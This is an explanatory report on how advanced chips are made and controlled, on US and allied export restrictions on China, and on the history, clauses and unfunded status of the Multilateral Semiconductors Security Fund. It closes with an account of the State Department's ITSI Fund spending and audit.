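# Multilateral semiconductor security funds and allied export restrictions on China

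## How chips are made, subsidised and controlled across borders

The United States Congress authorised the Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund in January 2021 so that America and partner governments could jointly pay for secure supplies of computer chips. A partner can join only if its restrictions on exporting chip technology to China are "substantively equivalent" to the American ones. The fund is part of a wider American policy, dating from about 2018, of building up chip production at home and in friendly countries while keeping the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build many of those machines, have partly followed this policy. South Korea, the European Union and China also have large interests at stake, as do the companies that train and run AI models, because their work depends on the most advanced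 chips.

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, the switches it uses to compute or store data. The industry grades logic chips, the ones that compute, by "node", a figure in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The figure once gave the size of the chip's smallest feature but is now only a rough label of how advanced the chip is. Chips at smaller nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same computing. American export rules treat logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below as advanced. The leading factories now make chips at 3 and 2 nanometres.

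### From a design to a finished AI chip

Nvidia designs AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train or run AI models, but owns no factory. Its chip revenue reached $125.7 billion in 2025, 15.8% of the world total, according to figures from the research firm Gartner in the industry survey *Taiwan at the Core* (2026). Its engineers lay out the circuits with design software that comes almost entirely from three firms: Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned with American roots. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, forecast their 2025 shares at 32%, 30% and 13%, while *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at over 85%. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks. Around 2021, American firms held 52% of that market and Arm, a Japanese-owned British firm, held 43%, according to the Emerging Technology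 Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC. Its share of foundry revenue was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures include chips made with older manufacturing processes, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chipmaking.

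Inside the factory, machines build the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a film, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, over the film. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a mask bearing the circuit pattern to print that pattern in the resist. An etching machine cuts away the film where the resist no longer protects it. Implanters shoot foreign atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer, and inspection tools look for defects. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

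Lithography is the hardest step. The finest line spacing a scanner can print in one exposure, R, is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k reflects the difficulty of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for fine work use light of 193 nanometres. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, but a film of water between lens and wafer bends the light further and raises it to 1.35. This technique, DUV immersion lithography, prints down to about 38 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres and print down to 13 nanometres. An immersion scanner can still make finer chips if the factory splits one layer's pattern over several exposures, but the extra steps quickly raise the cost. At the 7-nanometre node, immersion needs up to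 34 patterning steps and EUV needs nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners, and it has never sold one to China. In 2025 it shipped 48 of them, along with 131 immersion machines. Tom's Hardware and *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on the 2025 investigation of toolmakers by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, both put ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83%. TrendForce (2025) put it at 94% for 2024. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, sell mostly older types of machine.

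American and Japanese firms lead in the other steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated each country's share of the 2024 world market from companies' own sales figures, counting sales under the seller's home country. A dash marks a small or unstated share.

| Chipmaking equipment | United States | Japan | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | – | 17% | 79% | close to zero |
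| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | – | 11% |
| Deposition | 61% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Tools for advanced packaging | 65% | 15% | – | 7% |

Tokyo Electron of Japan had 91% of the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist in 2025, according to figures that the investor-research firm Envalith reproduces.

An AI chip also needs fast memory beside it, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking layers of ordinary working memory (DRAM). Three companies share the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and America's Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate that the brokerage Bernstein derived from Korean export statistics (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스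 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). China's CXMT has 10% of the overall DRAM market but does not appear among the sellers of HBM.

Packaging is the last step. For AI chips, TSMC places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a common base, a technique it calls CoWoS. Demand for CoWoS has exceeded capacity since 2023, and TSMC has raised its monthly target to 125,000 wafers, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. More companies compete in simpler packaging, where Taiwan's ASE leads and four of the ten largest contractors are Chinese.

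### Why a few suppliers can stop a factory

Chipmakers spent $136.2 billion on equipment in 2025 according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, or $135.1 billion according to the industry association SEMI (2026). That is about a sixth of what the world spends on chips. Five companies receive about 80 to 85% of equipment spending: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Their leverage is disproportionate to their size because the manufacturing steps run in series, so a factory without a lithography scanner can't produce chips even if it has all the etchers and furnaces it needs.

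A newcomer would also struggle to copy an EUV scanner, because toolmakers depend on suppliers that are hard to replace. ASML makes only about 15% of the scanner's parts, and its *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 5,100 suppliers. One of them, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, is its only source of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. A Chinese rival would have to reproduce both the scanner and much of this network. Scanners also need spare parts, software and visiting engineers for as long as they run, so governments can restrict servicing as well as sales. Dutch rules already forbid ASML to raise the output of scanners installed in China by more than 1%, or to improve how accurately they align one layer on the next.

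Analysts call such a step a chokepoint. China has long tried to get round this one, and a 2015 state roadmap set the goal of a Chinese-made immersion scanner by 2025. When the House Select Committee reported in 2025, no Chinese company had brought a commercially viable one to market. Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024.

Export controls on a chipmaking tool work only if every country whose firms sell that tool applies them. Lam Research competes with Japan's Tokyo Electron in etching tools, so if only America banned sales, Chinese factories would buy from Tokyo Electron instead and be little affected. America makes no immersion scanners, and if only the Netherlands banned sales of ASML's, Japan's Nikon could still offer its own. Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that Washington approached the Dutch and Japanese governments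 for this reason after tightening its own rules in 2022.

A company can use its plants abroad to replace its own restricted exports from America. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that a new American rule would affect the tools KLA built in California. KLA also had plants in Israel and Singapore. The three big American toolmakers' combined sales to China were 1.1 times the value of America's equipment exports there in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, so by then most of what they sold to China shipped from other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a lawful way to avoid the controls.

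Between 2022 and 2024, non-American toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies rose substantially while Washington tightened the rules on their American competitors. The House Select Committee on the CCP treats this as proof that the rules put American companies at a disadvantage. That probably explains part of the increase, but Chinese factories were also buying early from all suppliers because they feared further controls, and the sales figures do not separate the two causes.

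### What a licence does, and how far American law reaches

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a particular item to a particular buyer for a particular use. For example, ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship an NXT:1980i, one of its older immersion scanners, to a factory in China. That model has been on the Dutch control list since September 2024, and the newer NXT:2000i and its successors have been on it since late 2023. ASML must describe the machine, the factory and the intended use in its application. Officials then approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The American process is similar. The exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, checks the destination, buyer and use, and if necessary applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy.

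A licence requirement still allows some exports, so two countries can list the same machine and treat its buyers quite differently, depending largely on their licensing policies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve; under case-by-case review, they start without that presumption. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, but it applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. An immersion scanner like the NXT:1980i also prints 28-nanometre chips for cars, so the presumption would not have applied to it even if it had been American. BIS later granted licences for sales of equipment to SMIC.

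Controls also differ in whom they cover. A countrywide control requires a licence to sell an item to any buyer in a country, while an end-user control applies only to named companies or factories. The House Select Committee found in 2025 that newer immersion lithography scanners were off limits to all of China, but older ones, such as the NXT:1980i, were off limits only to specific Chinese companies.

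End-user controls spare ordinary trade, since most chips go into cars, appliances and industrial machinery, but companies can reorganise faster than officials can list them. In September 2025 BIS listed Chinese firms that had allegedly passed controlled equipment to SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The House committee suspects that Lam Research had earlier moved some sales from restricted customers to newer companies standing in for them. McGuire (2025), testifying before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that only countrywide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production would be reliable. The evidence of diversion supports his conclusion, but countrywide controls cost toolmakers far more in lost sales, and most of the governments that would have to impose them are outside the United States.

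One way American law can apply to a Dutch machine is through its American parts. Under the de minimis threshold, a foreign-made item comes under American rules once controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed states such as Iran. If an NXT:1980i sold for, say, $60 million, ASML could put up to $15 million of controlled American components into it and still ship it to China without American permission. BIS can lower the threshold for particular goods. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for scanners of this class bound for factories making advanced chips, so that a single controlled American component brought a scanner under American rules unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government listed the NXT:1980i eleven months later and regained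 the decision on its sale.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it depends on how an item was made, whatever its share of American parts. BIS can claim jurisdiction over goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that any foundry in the world made with American tools for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. A scanner contains many chips, nearly all of which have passed through an American machine at some stage. The House committee therefore holds that BIS could lawfully apply the rule to any chipmaking equipment made anywhere. Whether to use the rule against an ally is a political question. In December 2024 BIS extended it to some foreign equipment, with exemptions for the Netherlands, Japan and other partners.

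### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the rules of October 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a forum in which 42 states agree common export control lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. It has been of little help in controlling exports to China. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any addition. The founding documents also rule out directing the arrangement against any particular state, and each member decides for itself whether to license the export of a listed item. During the Cold War the Western allies had a tighter body, CoCom, in which each member could veto another's exceptional sales to the Soviet bloc, but no similar body exists for China.

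The United States therefore acted alone, and on 7 October 2022 BIS issued the rules on which American policy still rests. They required a licence to send China any AI chip above set limits on computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded those limits, so Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. BIS restricted those versions too a year later, and the rules on AI chip sales have changed repeatedly since.

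For manufacturing, the rules controlled certain machines countrywide and other items according to their use. Any item under American jurisdiction now needed a licence if it was bound for a Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage chips with 128 or more layers. BIS announced a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and case-by-case review for foreign-owned ones. This distinction mattered a great deal to Samsung and SK hynix, which both have large plants in China. The rules also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and barred "US persons" (citizens, residents and companies) from helping advanced Chinese factories, even with goods that contained nothing American.

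Almost none of these controls applied to ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner. ASML built it in the Netherlands, no Dutch rule yet covered it, and the company could keep shipping immersion scanners to China as long as its American staff weren't involved. An estimated 70% of ASML's immersion machines went to Chinese customers in 2024.

### Two meanings of a secure supply chain

Politicians who speak of securing the chip supply chain may mean protecting their own country's supply from disruption, whether by an earthquake, a war over Taiwan or a hostile government. SEMI uses "supply chain resilience" in this sense when it lobbies Washington for policies aligned with those of US allies. Politicians may also mean denial, which is keeping the technology from a rival.

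Governments usually pursue supply security through subsidies. A single advanced factory can cost tens of billions of dollars, and TSMC alone invested $40.9 billion in 2025, so governments that want production on their own soil generally have to help pay for it. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the United States grants and a tax credit for chip factories. Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% in July 2025, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments*. China has subsidised its chip industry for longer. The House committee estimates the three rounds of its main state chip fund, the "Big Fund", at $100 billion, on top of some $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. Beijing also sees this spending as a way to secure supply, in its case against disruption from American export controls.

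The Security Fund offers money to secure chip supply on the condition that allies restrict exports to China. These two aims sometimes conflict. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they would need a licence to sell to China. At the time, China was holding up export licences for rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers could not easily buy elsewhere. In July China agreed to resume magnet exports, and BIS withdrew the software licence requirement.

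## The Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund, clause by clause

### From a $750 million proposal to section 9905

The Security Fund began as a small part of a bill about American factories. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the CHIPS for America Act on 10 June 2020, and Representatives Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui introduced it in the House the next day. The bill offered a 40% tax credit for chipmaking equipment and $10 billion in matching grants, which its sponsors planned to fund from tariffs, according to the American Institute of Physics. Section 7 proposed a $750 million "Multilateral Microelectronics Security Fund", which the State Department could spend jointly with partner governments over about ten years.

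The House text, U.S. Congress' *CHIPS for America Act* (2020), would have created this fund outright. The Secretary of State had to negotiate mutual commitments with partner governments and could spend nothing until they agreed. At a minimum, partners had to disclose their chip subsidies, adopt a common policy towards countries outside the scheme, harmonise their checks on exports to risky countries, agree policies on non-market economies and align their rules on supply chain security. Section 7 did not mention China or require anyone to match American export licensing. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors* (2020), described the joint funding as a way "to incentivize multilateral participation".

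Within six weeks, the design had expanded to include export controls. On 17 July Matsui filed an amendment to the House's annual defence bill that proposed a much more elaborate fund (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–57*, 2020). At least five other governments had to join before the State Department could use any money, and American contributions could never exceed 33% of the total. The cap applied from the first payment, so the partners would have had to pay first, and they would have needed to put in about $1.5 billion to draw $750 million from Washington. A board with five permanent members, each able to veto projects, would have run the fund. The list of commitments grew from five to twelve. One committed members to "establish substantially similar if not identical export controls licensing requirements" for the whole chip supply chain.

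The Senate adopted its own amendment on 21 July by 96 votes to 4, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor (2020). The House passed its defence bill the same day with an amendment from Matsui and McCaul, according to EMSNow's *Federal Investments in U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Research Gain Steam in Congress*. The Office of Senator John Cornyn said the fund's aims in the Senate version included "greater alignment in export control and foreign direct investment policies". The industry cared more about funding for domestic factories. In *Multilateral Microelectronics Security Fund*, SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, welcomed both amendments and then pressed for the tax credit, which neither contained.

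By December a new Senate bill, the *Creating Helpful Incentives for Producing Semiconductors for America and Foundries Act* (2020), used the fund's present name. The provision became law on 1 January 2021 as section 9905 of the defence act. Congress had dropped the $750 million, the five-partner minimum, the 33% cap and the board, and it now named China. Under Matsui's text, partners would have promised to align their export licensing, but section 9905 requires them to have done so before they sign.

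### What each clause requires

Section 9905 is codified at 15 U.S.C. § 4655. Its first clause allows but does not require the Treasury secretary to open a trust fund. If Treasury does not open one, it must send Congress a written explanation every year. If it does, it must invest any money the Fund does not immediately need in debt issued or guaranteed by the U.S. government, and the interest stays in the Fund.

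The Fund can hold only money that Congress appropriates. American law separates authorising a programme, which permits it to exist, from appropriating money for it. Section 9905 authorises the Fund but does not appropriate money for it. The Secretary of State can spend the Fund's money only as an appropriations act provides in advance.

Even if the Fund were full, its money would be unavailable until the Secretary of State had entered into an "arrangement or agreement" with partner governments on a common funding mechanism. The June 2020 bill had required an agreement. "Arrangement" is a looser term that diplomats often use for understandings that are not legally binding. Congress set no minimum number of partners, though it used the plural "governments".

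The equivalence condition comes next, under the heading "Consultation". Before signing, the Secretary of State must consult the Commerce Department and "shall ensure" that every partner "maintains" a licensing policy for sending semiconductor technology to China that is "substantively equivalent" to the American one. Section 9905 provides no waiver, and no associate status for a government that matches most of the American policy. The condition is narrower than Matsui's version, which covered licensing requirements in general, but much stricter about timing.

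The common funding mechanism itself is optional. If the State Department sets one up, it can pay for the development and adoption of secure chips and supply chains, including joint research. The department "should" use American money to draw contributions from partners, and it "should promote" efforts among them to do six things:

- require openness about subsidies to chip companies;
- adopt consistent policies towards countries that stay outside the mechanism and do not meet those openness requirements;
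- harmonise the treatment of chips, and the verification of exports, where the destination is a security risk;
- take a common position on the conduct of non-market economies in the chip trade;
- align policies on supply chain integrity and chip security, including intellectual property;
- harmonise their export controls on chips and their screening of foreign investment.

The subsidy commitment covers grants, tax that a government chooses not to collect, and payments to companies abroad. The verification commitment applies to any destination that at least one participating country considers a security risk. The last commitment partly repeats the equivalence condition, which already requires every partner to have matched American licensing towards China, but it also covers investment screening and exports to other destinations.

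In June 2020 the sponsors wanted commitments of this kind to be terms "upon which to condition any expenditure". The enacted wording is far weaker because it uses "should", which expresses a wish, instead of "shall", which normally creates a duty in an American statute. A government could therefore refuse to disclose any subsidies and still receive money, as long as its China licensing matched.

| Provision | Who acts | Force |
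|---|---|---|
| Open the Fund | Treasury | Optional |
| Explain each year why there is no Fund | Treasury | Binding until the Fund exists |
| Ensure that partners' China licensing is equivalent | State, consulting Commerce | Binding before any agreement |
| Set up the common funding mechanism | State, consulting six other offices | Optional |
| Seek cost sharing from partners | State | Encouraged |
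| Promote the six commitments | State | Encouraged |
| Notify Congress of large payments and new agreements | State | Binding |

A provision elsewhere in the same chapter of the U.S. Code also bars any money the chapter authorises from going to a "foreign entity of concern", a category aimed mainly at organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Terms that Congress left undefined

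Section 9905 contains no definitions, and the most important undefined term is "substantively equivalent". The word "substantively" suggests that a partner need not copy American rules line by line. But a policy could be equivalent because it covers the same goods, because officials apply the same presumption of denial, or because they end up refusing the same sales. A country could meet one of these tests and fail another. Congress did not choose between them, and it did not ask the Secretary of State to publish or certify a finding. In practice, the State Department would decide whether a partner's policy was equivalent after talking to Commerce.

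The term "semiconductor technology" is also open to interpretation. It plainly includes chipmaking machines, but section 9905 does not specify whether a partner must also match American policy on finished AI chips, design software or the servicing of machines already in China. Servicing matters a great deal for the Netherlands because Chinese factories use many ASML scanners.

The Fund's purpose is to support "measurably secure" semiconductors, but section 9905 does not explain how to measure their security. Elsewhere in her July 2020 amendment, Matsui had tied the phrase to supply chain and operational security standards under the previous year's defence act, but section 9905 has no such link. The next section of the same law sets up research on "metrology for security and supply chain verification", metrology being the science of measurement, so Congress apparently expected that at least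 some of the methods still had to be developed. Section 9905's clause on the common funding mechanism also omits "measurably" and refers only to "secure" semiconductors, which may be a drafting slip.

Congress did not define "partner" or "trusted foreign partners" either. That probably matters less, because a government has to pass the equivalence test anyway.

### Taking the Netherlands through the clauses

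If Treasury had opened the Fund, Congress had put money in it, and the Dutch government had asked to join, the State Department would have had to compare Dutch licensing policy towards China with America's. The result would have depended heavily on when it made the comparison.

In the summer of 2022 the Dutch might have met the fund's condition on export controls. That January the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade association, had told the Commerce Department that most of the chip-related items identified by the international control regimes were on the Wassenaar list (SIA, 2022), which the American and Dutch governments had both helped negotiate. ASML had sold no EUV scanners to China. The State Department would still have had to decide how much weight to give America's Entity List restrictions on SMIC and other companies.

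Once BIS issued its October 2022 rules, the unchanged Dutch policy fell well short of them. The Dutch listed newer immersion scanners in late 2023, but did not list the NXT:1980i until eleven months after BIS had extended its own controls to that model.

Both governments controlled the machine from September 2024, but matching control lists would not have settled whether the Netherlands met the equivalence condition, which concerns licensing policy. The State Department would have needed to know whether Dutch officials, like BIS, presumed denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories. It would also have had to decide whether the Netherlands needed its own versions of the American ban on citizens helping such factories and the American controls on any item sent to them. In December 2024 BIS exempted the Netherlands from its extended foreign direct product rule. That may mean Commerce considered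 Dutch controls close enough for that purpose, but it made that decision under different rules.

American policy also loosens. In 2025 Washington approved sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The Congressional Research Service noted concern among former officials that the government was trading security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, and it questioned the government's authority to take a share of the proceeds. By March 2026 the administration's terms required certain chips to undergo a security review in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) was analysing whether the law permitted this. It is unclear what a partner would have to copy. A Dutch policy of refusing all such sales would be stricter than the American one. It would presumably satisfy the aim of the condition, but it would not be "equivalent" in the ordinary sense.

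The short-lived American licence requirement for chip-design software shows how quickly the standard can change. If Germany, where Siemens is based, had copied the requirement in June 2025 to qualify for the Fund, Siemens would have been the only company still restricted a month later, after the United States lifted its own requirement.

This matters most before signature, when the State Department must ensure equivalence. The word "maintains" implies a lasting policy, but Congress did not require a second check or say what happens if a partner later relaxes its rules or the United States tightens its own. The Dutch could meet the test one year, fall behind the next and, on a literal reading, remain in the scheme. Any duty to keep rules equivalent after signature would have to come from the agreement itself.

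Once the Netherlands joined, the State Department would be expected to encourage it to disclose grants and tax breaks for ASML and its suppliers, including any payments to foreign companies such as Zeiss, though the Dutch could decline. The common mechanism could then pay for, for example, a joint research programme on more secure chips, but the department would first have to notify Congress of any commitment above $1 million.

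### Can the money buy alignment?

The Dutch example shows that the Fund, as enacted, can reward a government for restrictions it has already adopted but can hardly pay one to adopt them. A partner must first adopt restrictions that reduce its companies' sales. The State Department then judges those restrictions and signs an agreement, and only after that can it spend any money Congress has supplied. The June 2020 bill was better suited to bargaining because a government could have traded its commitments for funding in a single agreement. Matsui's amendment was also better suited to bargaining, despite its other demands.

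A government that cared only about the money would gain by aligning early if p × M > C, where p is the probability that the money arrives, M is the amount the government expects to receive, and C is the cost of the new restrictions. If the Dutch expected $100 million and saw a one-in-four chance of getting it, the prospect would be worth $25 million to them, less than half the assumed $60 million price of one immersion scanner.

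The $750 million in the 2020 bill, for all partners over about ten years, equals roughly 2% of what Chinese buyers spent with the five largest toolmakers in 2024 alone. The toolmakers' lost profits would be smaller than that spending, since profits are only part of sales and new controls would stop only some sales, but they would still exceed the $750 million.

But governments often change their laws in advance to qualify for something they want, as countries applying to join the European Union do for years before they become members. Section 9905 also leaves room for a package deal. The State Department could negotiate the funding agreement and the new Dutch controls together, then sign the agreement the day after the controls take effect, so that the Dutch would be exposed for one day. The department's duty to "ensure" equivalence can even be read as an instruction to bring equivalence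 about, not just to check for it.

This reply largely answers the objection about sequence, but it doesn't help much in practice because a package needs money. EU applicants can see a large budget and existing members. A Dutch minister looking at the Security Fund after 2021 would have seen no balance and no other participants, and the American negotiator could not have promised that Congress would provide either. The missing appropriation is a bigger obstacle than the order of the clauses.

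It is also possible that Congress meant the condition mainly as a safeguard. American taxpayers would have reason to object if they subsidised the chip industry of a country whose toolmakers were taking over Chinese orders that American companies had to refuse. For that purpose, it makes sense to require governments to align before they receive money, but they then need some other reason to align. The Dutch had at least one, because they listed their immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024 with no payment from the Fund. Their case doesn't show whether a well-financed offer would have brought those controls sooner.

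### What became of the Fund

The defence act of 2021 appropriated nothing for its chip programmes, according to *Current and Emerging U.S. Federal Policy Response* by BENS, a group of business executives concerned with national security. The paper also describes the first attempts to fund them. In June 2021 the White House finished a 100-day review of supply chains and recommended funding all the chip provisions, including the Security Fund. On 8 June the Senate passed a bill with $52 billion for chips, but it left out section 9905. At that stage no House bill included money for the chip programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations*.

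Congress finally funded the programmes in August 2022 but again put no money in the Security Fund. The enacted text, Tax Notes' *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), puts $500 million into a new State Department fund, the ITSI Fund, which may also carry out section 9905 "as appropriate". That is less than 1% of the $52.7 billion total given in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023). The equivalence condition applies to money in the Security Fund and to agreements to join its common mechanism, so the State Department can spend ITSI money on other chip supply chain projects abroad without first deciding whether the host country's export controls match America's.

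There is no public record that Treasury ever opened the Security Fund or that Congress put money into it. Section 9905 was still in the Code in April 2026, according to the legal database PolicyRisk. Treasury has little reason to open an empty account, and Congress has put its money into other accounts instead.

Treasury should by now have sent six explanations to the relevant committees of Congress. The first was due at the end of June 2021, 180 days after 1 January, and another has been due every year since. None appears to be public, but Treasury does not have to publish them, so it is unclear how many it has sent, if any. An adequate explanation could be short, since Treasury could simply point out that Congress had appropriated nothing.

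The State Department once had its own reporting duty, set out in older editions of the code such as Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). For each year in which the Fund had money available, the department had to tell Congress what partners had pledged, how it chose projects and who had received payments. Congress repealed this duty on 22 December 2023 in the defence act for fiscal 2024. The repeal made little difference at the time because there was no money to report on. If Congress financed the Fund later, however, the State Department would no longer have to give anyone a yearly account of the whole scheme.

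The State Department must give the committees two other notices. At least 15 days before the Fund commits more than $1 million, the department must tell them the amount, the recipient and the purpose. It must also notify them within 30 days after it enters into a new arrangement or agreement with partner governments. By then it will already have decided that their export policies match, and Section 9905 does not require the notice to explain how it reached that decision.

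## What the State Department's chip funds have paid for

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 created the State Department's International Technology Security and Innovation Fund (ITSI Fund) and appropriated $500 million for it, in five yearly instalments of $100 million starting in fiscal 2023. The fund is meant to support secure telecommunications, secure chips and chip supply chains, and "other emerging technologies".

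Under the rules described in the State Department inspector general's *Audit of the Department of State's Program Design Plan* (2024), the department may spend up to $5 million a year running the fund. It may also transfer money to the aid agency USAID, to the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, and to the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which lends to and invests in private projects abroad.

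### A fund without the equivalence condition

The ITSI Fund has no equivalence condition of its own, so the department can finance projects even in countries without chip export controls. The condition would apply only if the department used ITSI money to set up section 9905's common funding mechanism, which it has apparently never done.

Congress required the State Department to report how it planned to divide the money, and the department sent its plan for fiscal 2023 in November 2022. According to the department, it could not commit any of the money until March 2023, seven months after the Act became law. Congress had raised no objection to the plan by then.

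Without the condition, the department can also help a government that has not yet written its export controls, for example by training the officials who will draft and enforce them.

### How the department divided the first $100 million

Four offices working on chips received $57.05 million of the fiscal 2023 money. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which works on telecommunications networks, received $42.45 million, and the inspector general received the remaining $0.5 million. The department asked for the same split in fiscal 2024.

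| Office | Allocation, fiscal 2023 | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| International Security and Nonproliferation | $26.25 million | Export controls and protection of chip technology |
| Economic and Business Affairs | $24.5 million | New supply chains, especially chip assembly, testing and packaging |
| Energy Resources | $6 million | Mining and refining of critical minerals |
| Chief Economist | $0.3 million | Mapping supply, demand and bottlenecks |
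| Cyberspace and Digital Policy | $42.45 million | Secure telecommunications networks |
| Inspector General | $0.5 million | Oversight |

The nonproliferation bureau, which handles export controls, was allocated 46% of the money for chips. It helps foreign governments strengthen their rules, licensing and enforcement, and runs a platform on which a small group of supplier countries exchange export licensing data. The figures are allocations, so they do not show how much each office had paid out.

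The economic bureau mostly works on packaging, the last stage of production. The department said in its budget request that it wanted to develop the international environment that new American chip factories need. Those factories will send many of their finished wafers abroad for packaging, because most of the world's packaging plants are in Asia. A factory in Arizona does little to protect supply if the packaging plants are all in a few places.

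The department's plan also addressed minerals, at the start of the supply chain. It covered aluminium, arsenic, cobalt, copper and rare-earth elements, and aimed to move some mining and refining to Latin America and the Indo-Pacific. Its stated long-term objective for chips was to "re-wire the global supply chain", an ambitious goal for $57 million a year.

Chinese companies sell network equipment in developing countries at prices that European, South Korean, Japanese and American suppliers struggle to match, often with maintenance and upgrades included. To address this, the department planned to use the telecommunications money to train officials, help prepare network projects for investors and supply tools against cyberattacks.

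Before the department published its plans in March 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS held three roundtables with officials, embassies, companies and scholars. According to CSIS's *Protect, Promote, Secure*, many participants feared that the department would spread the money over too many countries and projects. They preferred a few pilot projects that others could copy. They also saw good opportunities in telecommunications, since most of the CHIPS Act's other money already supported chipmaking in the United States.

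The department gave the larger share to chips anyway. That choice is easier to defend for export controls than for factories, because the Commerce Department's CHIPS money subsidises plants and research in the United States but doesn't help foreign customs services recognise controlled chips. The participants' warning about spreading the money too thinly is harder to answer. If the economic bureau split its $24.5 million a year equally among eight countries, each would receive about $3 million.

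### Training, reviews and a university award

The department awarded $13.8 million to Arizona State University, which works with partner countries in the Americas and the Indo-Pacific to train workers and attract investment in chip assembly, testing and packaging. The award equals more than half of the economic bureau's allocation for one year. Packaging suits such a programme better than wafer production because packaging plants cost far less and employ more people per dollar invested.

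The department has also paid for reviews of partner countries' chip industries. Costa Rica, Panama and Vietnam were among the first partners in 2023, and India, Mexico and the Philippines followed. A review covers the companies already in the country, its regulations, and its needs for skilled workers and infrastructure. A government can use the findings to decide, for example, whether to spend first on technical colleges or on a more reliable power supply.

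It is hard to tell whether the reviews have changed anything. A new packaging plant would be the obvious sign of success, but Intel already had assembly and test plants in Costa Rica and Vietnam before the ITSI Fund existed. If a company expands there now, the review may have helped, or the company may have followed Intel.

The results of export control training are also hard to measure. A country that packages chips for foreign companies needs a law that lets it stop a shipment, a list of controlled goods, licensing officers who understand the list and customs officers who check what leaves the port. American trainers can help with each of these. Ideally, the training would reduce the number of diverted chips, but nobody has a reliable count of those. A government can more easily count the officials who attended a course, but attendance is little evidence of what they stopped afterwards.

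### The inspector general's audit

The inspector general's auditors examined the programme between August 2023 and January 2024 and published their findings in August 2024. They looked only at how the department had planned the work in fiscal 2023. They did not assess whether any project had succeeded, which would have been very hard to judge so early.

The auditors found that the department's planning generally followed four of the six principles in its own manual. The department fitted the work into existing strategies, studied the conditions that might affect it, set goals, and drew up "logic models", charts linking the money spent to the results that officials hope for. The chip and telecommunications offices each made their own logic model and contributed to a joint one.

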